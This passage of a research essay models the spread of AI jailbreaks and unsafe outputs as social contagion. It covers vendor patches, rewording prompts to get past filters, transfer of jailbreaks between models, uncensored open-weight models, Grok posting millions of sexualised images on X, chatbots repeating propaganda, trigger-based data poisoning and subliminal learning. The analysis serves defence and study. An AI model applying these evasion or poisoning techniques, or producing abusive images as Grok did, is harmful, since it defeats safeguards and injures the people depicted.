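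In *Multiple social platforms reveal actionable signals for software vulnerability awareness*, Shrestha, Sathanur and colleagues (2020) used these labels to follow discussions of nearly 22,000 flaws between January 2015 and September 2017. The results match several of the predictions. Half of the Twitter cascades contained no more than two posts, while the largest contained 329. On Reddit, the median discussion had 14 posts and the largest had 8,662. Security news accounts and well-known experts could spread information far on Twitter.

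The flaws spread only partly between platforms, even though the discussions were public. About 47% of all the flaws appeared first on GitHub, and the rest were split almost equally between Twitter and Reddit. Of the 11,448 flaws mentioned on Twitter, 42% also came up on GitHub and only 14% on Reddit. So an item can stay on one platform without anyone keeping it secret, perhaps because people elsewhere aren't interested.

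More severe flaws led to larger discussions on Twitter, which suggests that content matters as well as audience. But a mention of a flaw is often a warning, so this study measures awareness rather than use of exploits.

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, come closer to measuring interest in the exploits themselves. They collected 19,572 GitHub repositories that mention particular flaws, most of them with exploit code or related tools. For each flaw, they counted the distinct users who had created, bookmarked or copied a repository. They then checked which flaws attackers were known to have used:

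| Flaws with a repository on GitHub | Number | Known to have been used in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7,978 | 1,398 (18%) |
| At least 12 interested users | 2,012 | 873 (43%) |

Popularity is therefore a useful clue, although attackers are not known to have used most of the popular flaws. The interest doesn't seem to have come from official lists of exploited flaws. Among flaws with some activity in the month before the US government listed them, interactions averaged 176 in the busiest 30 days before the listing and 14 in the busiest 30 days after it.

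*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats public exploit code as a measure of supply and attacks as a measure of use, and finds the two only loosely linked. Attackers leave much of the published code unused, and many attacks rely on unpublished code. Jailbreaks probably have a similar gap between what is shared publicly and what is used. Hundreds of people may vote for a prompt they never run, while a paid service runs a different one thousands of times in private.

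Exploits differ from jailbreak prompts in ways that limit the comparison. Some GitHub repositories contain fake exploits that infect the computers of people who run them, so endorsements may matter more for exploits than for jailbreak prompts, which are only text. Using an exploit also tends to require more skill, so a smaller share of the people who see one can try it.

### The data that would decide

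For jailbreaks, researchers would need to know who copied which post, who saw it without acting, and what happened when people tried it:

| Question | Records needed | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Did people get the prompt from one another or from a common source? | The post or page that each person copied | Long chains of copying, or most copies leading back to one page |
| Is one exposure enough? | Everyone who saw the prompt, how often, from whom, and whether they tried it | A second source adding more than the independent-cascade formula predicts, within the same forum |
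| Does testing control the spread? | Each person's attempts before posting | Successful users reposting far more often than people who failed or never tried |
| Are delays due to scarce ties or secrecy? | People who belong to both communities and when they saw the prompt | Few such people, or many who saw the prompt and didn't repost it |

The first kind of record already exists for software flaws. *Inferring mechanisms of response prioritization on social media under information overload* uses nearly 890,000 events from GitHub, Reddit and Twitter over three months of 2017. Each event has a time, an anonymous user and, if it was a response, the event it answered. Researchers could build a similar dataset for jailbreak posts, though they would have to match prompts by wording, and the dataset would still miss people who copied a prompt without replying.

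Exposure counts are much harder to get, and the number of friends who have adopted something is a poor substitute. In the nomination games that Cheng and colleagues studied on Facebook, participants had seen an average of only 1.3 posts about the game before joining, although a typical participant joined after about six friends had taken part. The friend count alone looks like evidence of complex contagion. Measuring exposure required Facebook's own records of who had viewed what.

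Platforms record who saw a prompt, and vendors record who tried it and whether it worked. Linking these records would raise serious privacy problems. An experiment could avoid some of them by using harmless prompts, such as ones meant to make a chatbot answer only in rhyme. Researchers could randomly vary whether a prompt works and how many endorsements people see, then track who tries it and who passes it on. This wouldn't capture the fear of an account ban, but it would separate the effect of testing from the effect of reputation.

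Observational data are becoming harder to collect. Twitter and Reddit restricted free access to their data in 2023. As Akhoundali and colleagues were finishing their work, GitHub stopped letting people see which users had bookmarked a repository.

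## What changes when users share a few models that vendors can alter?

Whether a jailbreak works depends mainly on the AI model, whereas a rumour's success depends partly on the person who hears it. Millions of people use the same few models. Shen and colleagues found that about 90% of the jailbreak prompts they examined on FlowGPT named GPT-3.5 as their target. By changing that one model, OpenAI could affect all of those prompts at once, whoever had them.

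### One change for every user

A patch is a vendor's change to a model or its filters that stops a known jailbreak for all users at once. In the earlier example, the prompt worked for 60% of the people who tried it, and the reproduction number *R* was 1.2. If a patch cuts the chance of success to 10% and the other numbers stay the same, *R* becomes

200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

Ten posts would then lead to only two more, and the spread would soon die out. A weaker patch could also stop the spread, because in this example *R* falls below 1 once the prompt works less than half the time.

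In most cascade models, people become resistant one at a time. A platform would have to persuade five out of every six users to ignore jailbreaks to get the same reduction, or work out which users had the most influence. A vendor can patch a model without knowing anything about the network, because the patch applies equally to a forum's most prolific member, to the one person who connects two Discord servers, and to people who haven't heard of the jailbreak yet.

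But a patch is more reliable at stopping people from using a prompt than at stopping them from posting it. People who repost a prompt without trying it may continue after it stops working, so the jailbreak could keep circulating as a rumour. A patch also can't take back the answers people already have.

Retries can weaken a patch too. Someone who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. If everyone tried ten times, *R* would be back up to 1.3. However, retrying the same prompt won't help if a filter recognises its wording, because every attempt will fail for the same reason.

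Vendors can also give different safeguards to different users of the same underlying model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. The same prompt might therefore work for one person and fail for another, although the vendor still decides who gets which safeguards.

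### OpenAI's update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues tested the same jailbreak prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of forbidden questions that each version answered:

| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | 11 largest families, average | 11 largest families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41% | 69% | nearly 100% | 64% | 100% |
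| 13 June | 41% | 67% | nearly 100% | 61% | 100% |
| 6 November | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The researchers tested 55 prompts from the largest families, and 39 (70.9%) succeeded less than a tenth of the time on the November version. That version refused even when they combined these prompts with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is. They suspect that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves.

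The first column of results supports this. Without a jailbreak, the model answered as many forbidden questions as before, including many requests for legal advice or political campaign material. So by November, adding a well-known jailbreak to a question made the model less likely to answer it.

Rewording a prompt can get it past a safeguard that recognises wording. When Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective of the main prompts, its success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. Most prompts recovered much less. The same change raised the average success rate from 0.103 to 0.279, and none of the six kinds of rewording they tried raised it above 0.388. With the other numbers from the example, an average reworded prompt would still not succeed often enough to keep spreading, but the best one would have an *R* of about 1.7.

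A reworded prompt also has to start again from a single post. If the new version restores *R* to 1.2, about 69% of such posts would still start chains that die out by chance. But if ten people each post their own version, there is a 98% chance that at least one chain keeps growing. How long a patch stays effective may therefore depend on how many people revise the prompt. The few accounts that kept refining jailbreaks for months could matter more after a patch than before it.

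The dates only partly support the idea that patches ended whole families of prompts. In six of the 11 largest families, the last recorded version appeared before the November update, while similar prompts still worked about two-thirds of the time on the June model. In the other five, new versions appeared after the update. People may have lost interest in the first six, or OpenAI may have changed the ChatGPT website between the model versions that Shen and colleagues tested.

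### Patching in 2025 and 2026

No vendor appears to publish figures on how long jailbreaks usually survive, so the evidence on speed comes from individual cases. The best documented is Anthropic's Fable 5. By 12 June 2026, three days after its release, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) had reported that a researcher got past its filters in less than two days.

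Researchers at Amazon had also found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, so the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. For the next 19 days, the suspension stopped the public from jailbreaking the model, but also from using it for ordinary work.

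The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a small AI system that acts as a filter. Anthropic reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. It was ready within 18 days of the suspension, but this is probably a poor guide to the usual speed because governments don't demand fixes for most jailbreaks.

Anthropic designed the classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, which should make it harder to defeat by rewording than a safeguard that recognises particular prompts. But programmers sometimes want the same behaviour for good reasons, so the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin by deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless. A vendor can therefore make a patch more durable by accepting more false alarms,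 but only as many as customers will tolerate.

Even strong filters have not stopped every jailbreak. Anthropic found that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. When the company invited outsiders to break the filters, one universal jailbreak, which works for almost any forbidden question, still got through.

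Testing before release follows a similar pattern. OpenAI says it worked in rounds with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks against safeguards on biological topics, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. With a later model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round before launch, some of them within hours, according to a summary by Penligent, a security company. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

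*The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), concludes that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models, but that the underlying weakness remains. In a cascade model, each patch would end one outbreak but leave the population vulnerable to the next.

A new model can also be more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the one it replaces. Gasmi and colleagues tested prompts from early 2025 and found that success rates fell from 1.9% to 0.6% across successive OpenAI models, but rose from 1.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 4% on the Claude 4 models. They warn that their study covered only five months, but a jailbreak that has stopped working could work again after an upgrade, as some news stories return after a quiet period.

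Vendors can guard against this by testing old jailbreaks on each new model, as OpenAI did with Astra. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these tests, so they can't show how often jailbreaks succeed among the public, but they suggest that resistance can improve considerably from one model to the next.

A jailbreak may also stop working sooner if it becomes popular. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums if they reveal information about biological threats. Suppose each public post of a prompt has a 1% chance of leading someone to report it. The chance of at least one report is then 5% after five posts and 63% after 100. Repetition usually helps a rumour spread. It also brings a jailbreak more users, but it makes the vendor more likely to patch it. If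 this effect is strong, large outbreaks should be rarer than a standard cascade model predicts, and prompts that stay in small private groups should keep working longer.

### When a prompt works on several models

A jailbreak transfers when it was made for one model but also works on another. If jailbreaks transfer easily, one vendor's patch may only move users to a competitor's model.

Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that jailbreak prompts transferred between models. The effect was clearest on questions that the second model usually refused without a jailbreak. Most of the prompts targeted ChatGPT, yet the best ones worked between 91% and 97% of the time on four models from other developers. The averages show less transfer, because some of those models answered many forbidden questions even without a jailbreak. On Google's PaLM2, jailbreaks raised the average share of questions answered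 only from 53% to 56%, compared with a rise from 41% to 69% on GPT-3.5. For questions about illegal activity, which PaLM2 usually refused, they raised it from 13% to 49%.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) offers an explanation of why jailbreaks transfer between models. A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, before it answers. If two models represent texts in similar ways, a prompt that exploits a flaw in one should often exploit the same flaw in the other.

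The similarity measure compares pairs of models on the same 10,000 harmless prompts, using each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours within each model. Similarity is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in either. With three neighbours instead of 100, a question about bread might be closest to questions about cake, yeast and ovens in one model, and to cake, yeast and wine in the other. Two of the four neighbours appear in both lists, so the similarity is 0.5.

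The researchers compared 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tried 33 jailbreak strategies on each of 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to every combination from each model. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score for producing helpful, harmful answers, and counted it as successful on a second model if its best response there scored at least half the maximum.

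When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee safety. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among the larger models. Angell and colleagues then trained three models on harmless answers from a model in another family. Each became more similar to the model that supplied its answers, and jailbreaks transferred better between the two, which suggests that similarity helps to cause transfer.

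Gasmi and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that successful jailbreaks often exploit the characteristics of a particular model. They inferred this because few of their ways of altering a prompt passed the 2% mark on more than one family of models.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Angell and colleagues measured whether the jailbreaks that work best on one model also tend to work on another. That can be true even if most jailbreaks fail on the second model. Gasmi and colleagues required each alteration to pass a fixed success rate of 2%, but attacks succeeded on OpenAI's models only 1.3% of the time on average. A typical alteration would therefore have fallen short on those models even if the same alterations worked best on every model. The commercial models in Gasmi and colleagues' study may also have differed more from one another than the open-weight models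 did, and may have had extra filters.

A prompt's spread between platforms depends on how well it transfers between models, because members of different communities may use different ones. Suppose a prompt works 60% of the time on the model it was written for and 10% of the time on another. In a forum whose members are split equally between the two models, its average chance of success is 35%, and *R* in the running example is 0.7. If the prompt works 50% of the time on the second model, the average is 55% and *R* is 1.1. A prompt that transfers poorly can therefore reach a new forum through a bridge tie but fail to spread there.

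Gasmi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this matters. Prompts from Discord succeeded 3.9% of the time on Claude models and 1.6% on OpenAI's, while prompts from GitHub succeeded 0.9% of the time on Claude models and 1.8% on OpenAI's. These differences are small, and nobody knows which models the members of each community used. But they suggest another possible reason, besides scarce ties and secrecy, why prompts spread slowly between platforms. A prompt may need rewriting for a different model before its new readers can use it.

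If jailbreaks transfer well between models, a patch to one model would also be less likely to end their spread. Users could take a blocked prompt to another company's model, where it could keep spreading while people adapted it to work on the first model again.

### Models that vendors can't patch

A vendor can alter a model that runs on its own computers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. If the vendor publishes a safer version, each user still has to choose to install it, so the fix spreads from person to person like other software. Until a user does, any jailbreak that worked on the old copy will still work.

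These copies can keep a prompt in circulation after the major vendors have blocked it. Suppose 10% of users run an unpatched model on which the prompt works 60% of the time, while it works only 10% of the time for everyone else. The average chance is 15%, so *R* is 0.3 and the prompt dies out. But if the users of the unpatched model have their own forum, *R* there is still 1.2, and the prompt can keep spreading among them. The outcome therefore depends on network structure, which made no difference to the vendor's patch.

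Many people who want an unrestricted model don't need a jailbreak, because they can download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* counts more than 6,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that their publishers label with terms such as "uncensored". People and programs downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The number of new ones rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026.

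ThreatDown sells security products, and these figures don't show how many people use the models. One person may download several, and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. Publishers also label the models themselves, so some models may refuse more than advertised. Even so, the growth suggests that some users now share modified models instead of prompts, which studies that count only prompts would miss.

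Strict filters may push legitimate users in the same direction. ThreatDown also describes how Hugging Face's security team tried to use a leading commercial model to analyse records of a break-in. The model's safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish the defenders from attackers, so the team used an open-weight model on its own computers. If many people respond to false alarms this way, a stricter patch could reduce the share of users that the next patch reaches.

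Patching is also limited because AI models can now generate jailbreaks automatically, so the same technique may appear in several places without anyone passing it on.

### Harm and the number of users

A successful patch reduces the number of people who can use a jailbreak, but harm may not fall in proportion. Most people who try a jailbreak may only be curious, while a few have the skill and motive to do serious damage.

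Suppose 10,000 curious users each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious incident, and one capable attacker has a 5% chance. The curious users account for 0.01 expected incidents and the attacker for 0.05, five times as many. The comparison depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If each curious user's chance is one in 100,000, together they account for 0.1 expected incidents, twice as many as the attacker.

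The skill needed to break a well-defended model seems to be rare. In a 2025 challenge to beat Anthropic's classifiers, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, only four teams passed all eight levels, and only one of those used a universal jailbreak. Some of the others may have lacked time or interest rather than skill. Breaking a model is also a different skill from using its answers in an attack, but someone who can do both doesn't need a popular prompt.

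Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The four scores, none of which counts users, combine into a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last.

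If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the level is 0 whatever the other scores would be. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, such a jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner can find it, so the same jailbreak would score 0 even if a million people used it.

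Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, proposed the scale after the dispute over Fable 5 and considers the jailbreaks of that model reported so far to be minor. In the Amazon case, it argues that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. CNAS describes the severity of that jailbreak as contested. The scale is still a draft, and it rates potential harm rather than what attackers have done.

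Popularity matters indirectly, since a prompt that reaches more people is more likely to reach someone dangerous. If one reader in 5,000 is a capable attacker, a post with 100 readers has about a 2% chance of reaching one, and a post with 10,000 readers has about an 86% chance. The increase in risk may be smaller than this, because the most capable readers are also the most likely to find a jailbreak without help.

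Some kinds of harm grow with the number of people using a jailbreak. Once an image jailbreak works, making a sexualised image of a classmate takes little skill, and each additional user can create another victim, so a vendor would have good reason to watch how widely the jailbreak is spreading. For cyberattacks, the number of posts about a jailbreak could be badly misleading. The technique in Amazon's report apparently came from a small group of researchers and had not spread widely, yet it led to the suspension of Fable 5 for everyone.

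## What happens once unsafe outputs are shared online?

Research on misinformation should fit unsafe outputs better than it fits jailbreak prompts, because people can share a finished image or text without having to get a prompt to work. But a post on the open web can also reach other AI models without any user passing it on, through a chatbot's web search or the text that companies collect to train new models.

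### The Grok images on X

The best-measured case is a wave of sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced around New Year 2026. Grok has a public account on X, which belongs to the same company. At the time, anyone could reply to a photo there and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, says that requests to undress people escalated throughout December. On 31 December, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

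Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it. To estimate how many were sexualised, they ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made its own estimate from a random sample of 20,000. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a third estimate, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

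| Estimate by | Period | What it counts | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | About 3 million | 270,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour | 160,000 |

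The three agree fairly well, given their different definitions and dates. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the Center's sample. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives 23,000 as a minimum, but it is near the middle of that range.

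### Requests that anyone could see

Most of these users didn't need a jailbreak to get unsafe outputs. AI Forensics found that Grok made the images in response to simple requests.

The requests were also public. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly all under someone else's post. Anyone reading the thread could see the original photo, the wording of the request and the result, then make their own request.

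This changes the earlier formula for a jailbreak's reproduction number, in which the last factor is the chance that a successful user reposts the prompt. Grok did the reposting itself, so that factor was effectively 1. In the invented example, *R* was 1.2. With automatic posting it would be

200 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 = 6.

A reply deep in a thread probably reaches fewer people than a separate post, so the real increase may have been smaller. Still, xAI had removed the user's decision about whether to tell anyone, which is the point where most jailbreaks stop spreading.

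There is some evidence that users copied each other. *Grok'd*, by the British research organisation CIR, examined more than 1,600 image requests from one hour on 7 January. Over half used similar or repeated language, and dozens were nearly identical. However, CIR had searched for particular keywords, which makes any sample look more repetitive, and the requests were short enough that two people could easily write the same one independently. Bouchaud gives a more convincing example, in which a teenager asked Grok for a harmless picture of herself and several users demanded one degrading alteration after another under her post.

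It is less clear whether the wave was a broadcast or a long chain. Musk has one of the largest audiences on X, and the timing suggests that many people got the idea from that one post. But requests were already increasing, and news coverage soon gave people another way to hear about them. On this evidence, the wave resembles the spread of pictures on Twitter, where most of the largest cascades were close to pure broadcasts. To confirm this, researchers would need X's records of which images each user had seen before making a request.

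The evidence on who drove the wave is also incomplete. The 20,000 images Bouchaud collected came from about 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each. Many of those users had probably made other images that the sample missed, which would make the true average higher. CIR attributes a substantial part of the abuse to prolific accounts but gives no percentage. Six of the 20 most active accounts had joined X in 2025, so most were not new accounts created for the abuse.

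### The effect of X's restrictions

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. Before the change, subscribers had made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data. If they had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%, even though the model was no more likely to refuse a request.

The model's behaviour also changed. About half the images in the first sample showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. X announced its new safeguards on 15 January, so it had apparently begun to introduce them earlier. If volume fell by 78% and the share fell from 50% to 10%, about 4% of the original number of such images would remain. No measured total confirms this figure, but Conger and colleagues also describe a significant reduction after the first restriction.

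Like a patch, this intervention applied to every user at once, but it worked mainly on X. AI Forensics reports that people could still make sexualised images with Grok on 20 January, and CIR found that Grok's own website required no login. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that users were already exploiting.

Reuters reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves and each other after X announced the safeguards. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. A difference that large would happen by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of improvement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

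By then, though, Grok's public account was no longer flooding X with such images. Someone who makes an image privately can still harm the person in it, but strangers can't see or imitate the image unless its maker posts it. X's restrictions may therefore have done more to stop copying than to stop abuse.

They also did nothing about images that people had already made. On 2 January, Bouchaud found most of the content still online, although Grok's account had publicly acknowledged the abuse. Each copy of an image has to be removed separately.

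Demand for such images existed before Grok and can be met by other tools. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analysed 282,154 posts from 4chan communities that make sexual images of people without their consent. Grok made up 12.9% of mentions of AI models (1,295), slightly more than the image generator Stable Diffusion, though a mention doesn't prove that the person used the model. The forum had about 22 posts by people who make images for every post that taught others how, so outputs can be far more visible than the techniques behind them.

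Demand may even rise when the authorities act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied a 4chan board where most posts ask for deepfake pornography. After the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing such images, the board received on average about 3,294 more posts than it would have otherwise, according to a statistical estimate. The increase stood out more than any other in a comparison of ten cases, which gives a *p*-value of 0.1. This is fairly weak evidence, although the test could not have produced a stronger result with only ten cases.

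Official investigations might provide better data on how the images spread. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when the British regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Vergnolle writes that the European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, and that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok.

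### AI-made and ordinary misinformation

The images on X spread partly because people could make their own. Most AI-made misinformation is closer to an ordinary rumour, with viewers passing on a finished item. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-made and other misinformation using 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Every post had a Community Note, a correction written by users, that enough people with different views had rated helpful. An AI model classed posts as AI-made if their notes described them that way, which gave 6,024 posts, or about 7%.

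The AI-made posts were significantly more likely to go viral than the others. They tended to come from smaller accounts, so audience size doesn't readily explain the difference, just as it didn't explain the spread of false stories on Twitter. They were also more often entertaining, and the researchers' AI model rated them less believable and less harmful. People may have shared many of them as jokes or curiosities.

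AI may not be the reason for the difference. About 87% of the AI-made posts had an image, video or animation, compared with 70% of the others, and visuals may attract more attention whoever makes them. The method also counts a post as AI-made only if somebody noticed that AI was involved. A convincing fake would count as ordinary misinformation if its note said only that the event never happened, which could make AI-made posts seem less believable than they are. Posts that nobody corrected are missing, so the comparison can't show how often AI-made falsehoods fail to spread.

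Disbelieving some unsafe outputs also prevents less harm than disbelieving a rumour. A sexualised picture can humiliate the person it shows even if everyone knows it is fake.

Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, examined text known to come from jailbroken models. They used GPT-3.5 to write 109 jailbreak prompts about three false health claims, such as that the COVID-19 pandemic was a hoax. They ran each prompt three times on each of three models, which gave 981 responses. Depending on the model, 81% to 89% of the responses contained misinformation. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5.

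Compared with 791 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, the models' responses were more structured and relied less on personal stories. Both cited fake sources and appealed to authority. Simple text classifiers told the models' responses from the Reddit posts 99% of the time, but separated true from false Reddit posts only 86.5% of the time.

A platform shouldn't expect 99% in practice. The jailbroken responses were all about three claims, but the Reddit posts covered many subjects, so a classifier could have done well just by recognising the topic. Someone could also ask a model to write in the style of a personal story. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to jailbreak or write less recognisably. Hussain and colleagues did not measure whether people shared either kind of text, so the study provides no direct evidence about spread. If personal stories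 persuade people better than structured arguments do, jailbroken text could be less contagious than ordinary misinformation, but that would need a separate test.

### Propaganda sites in chatbot answers

A chatbot with web search reads pages while preparing an answer, so a false article can affect its answers minutes after publication. The effect usually ends when the page disappears or the search tool stops returning it. Text in training data takes months to have an effect but may remain in the model for as long as people use it.

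The best-known dispute about propaganda concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was reaching people through chatbots even though its own sites had few readers. If so, the usual measures of a cascade, such as shares and followers, would miss most of the network's influence.

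*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller problem. In its tests of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these cases to data voids, topics that reliable sources have barely covered. A search on such a topic returns whatever has been published, whether or not anyone planned to influence chatbots.

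Both results could be right because the tests differed. NewsGuard started from claims the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts presupposed the claim or asked for an article repeating it. It therefore tested chatbots under pressure, so its result is a poor estimate of what a typical user sees. The two explanations also call for different remedies. If data voids are the cause, publishing a few accurate articles on neglected topics should help, whereas a deliberate campaign might move to new topics.

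### A small number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text this takes. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

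About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, so it would have required about 5,000 documents if success depended on the share of poisoned text. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text.

This resembles a threshold that depends on the number of adopting neighbours rather than their share, as in Centola and Macy's example of the urban legend. Billions of clean documents did not protect the larger models, perhaps because almost none contained the phrase, so the models did not learn from them to respond to it differently.

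The experiment doesn't show that 250 stray unsafe outputs would corrupt a model. The researchers wrote their documents for a single purpose and used the same trigger in each, while ordinary outputs on the web are varied and mixed with criticism, refusals and corrections. The behaviour they taught, producing gibberish, was also simple. In smaller tests of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's conduct, a roughly constant number of examples could also make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. But it is uncertain whether the pattern extends to much larger models or more complicated behaviour. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past a company's filters, and their effect would have to survive later safety training.

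### Traits in innocuous-looking data

A filter can remove text that looks harmful, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model may pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. The researchers gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards.

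Undesirable traits also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher had learned to give harmful answers, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A proposed mathematical explanation starts with two models that have the same parameters. If one learns something new and the other takes a small training step to imitate its outputs, on any subject, that step cannot move the second model further from the first. Imitating the numbers can therefore also bring the student closer to the teacher's view of owls. The proof covers only one very small step under idealised conditions, while real training takes many.

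*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that subliminal learning is fragile. It depended on a few points in the text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different words or digits, and rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. This makes accidental transfer through the open web less likely, since web text comes from many models and people edit it. The risk seems greater when a company trains a new model on the outputs of a closely related one.

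Shared ancestry may not be necessary for every kind of transfer. Angell and colleagues trained models on harmless answers from another model family, and those models came to share more of that family's weakness to jailbreaks. This is a vulnerability rather than a preference or a goal, but it also spread through data that a content filter would have passed.

### A two-layer epidemic model

These experiments follow an effect from data to a model. The model's outputs may then enter the next collection of data, completing a loop. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) describes this loop as two linked epidemics, one among collections of text (corpora) and one among AI models. Synthetic text, which is written by AI, spreads through both, and models that train on too much of it lose quality and variety. This damage is called model collapse.

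Each corpus or model is clean, contaminated or recovered. A corpus is contaminated when its share of synthetic data is high enough to make models trained on it measurably worse, and it recovers when somebody filters it. A model recovers when its maker retrains it on clean data. In the version that Wang recommends, recovered corpora and models can become contaminated again.

With the subscript 1 for corpora and 2 for models, the number of contaminated corpora, *I*₁, changes at the rate

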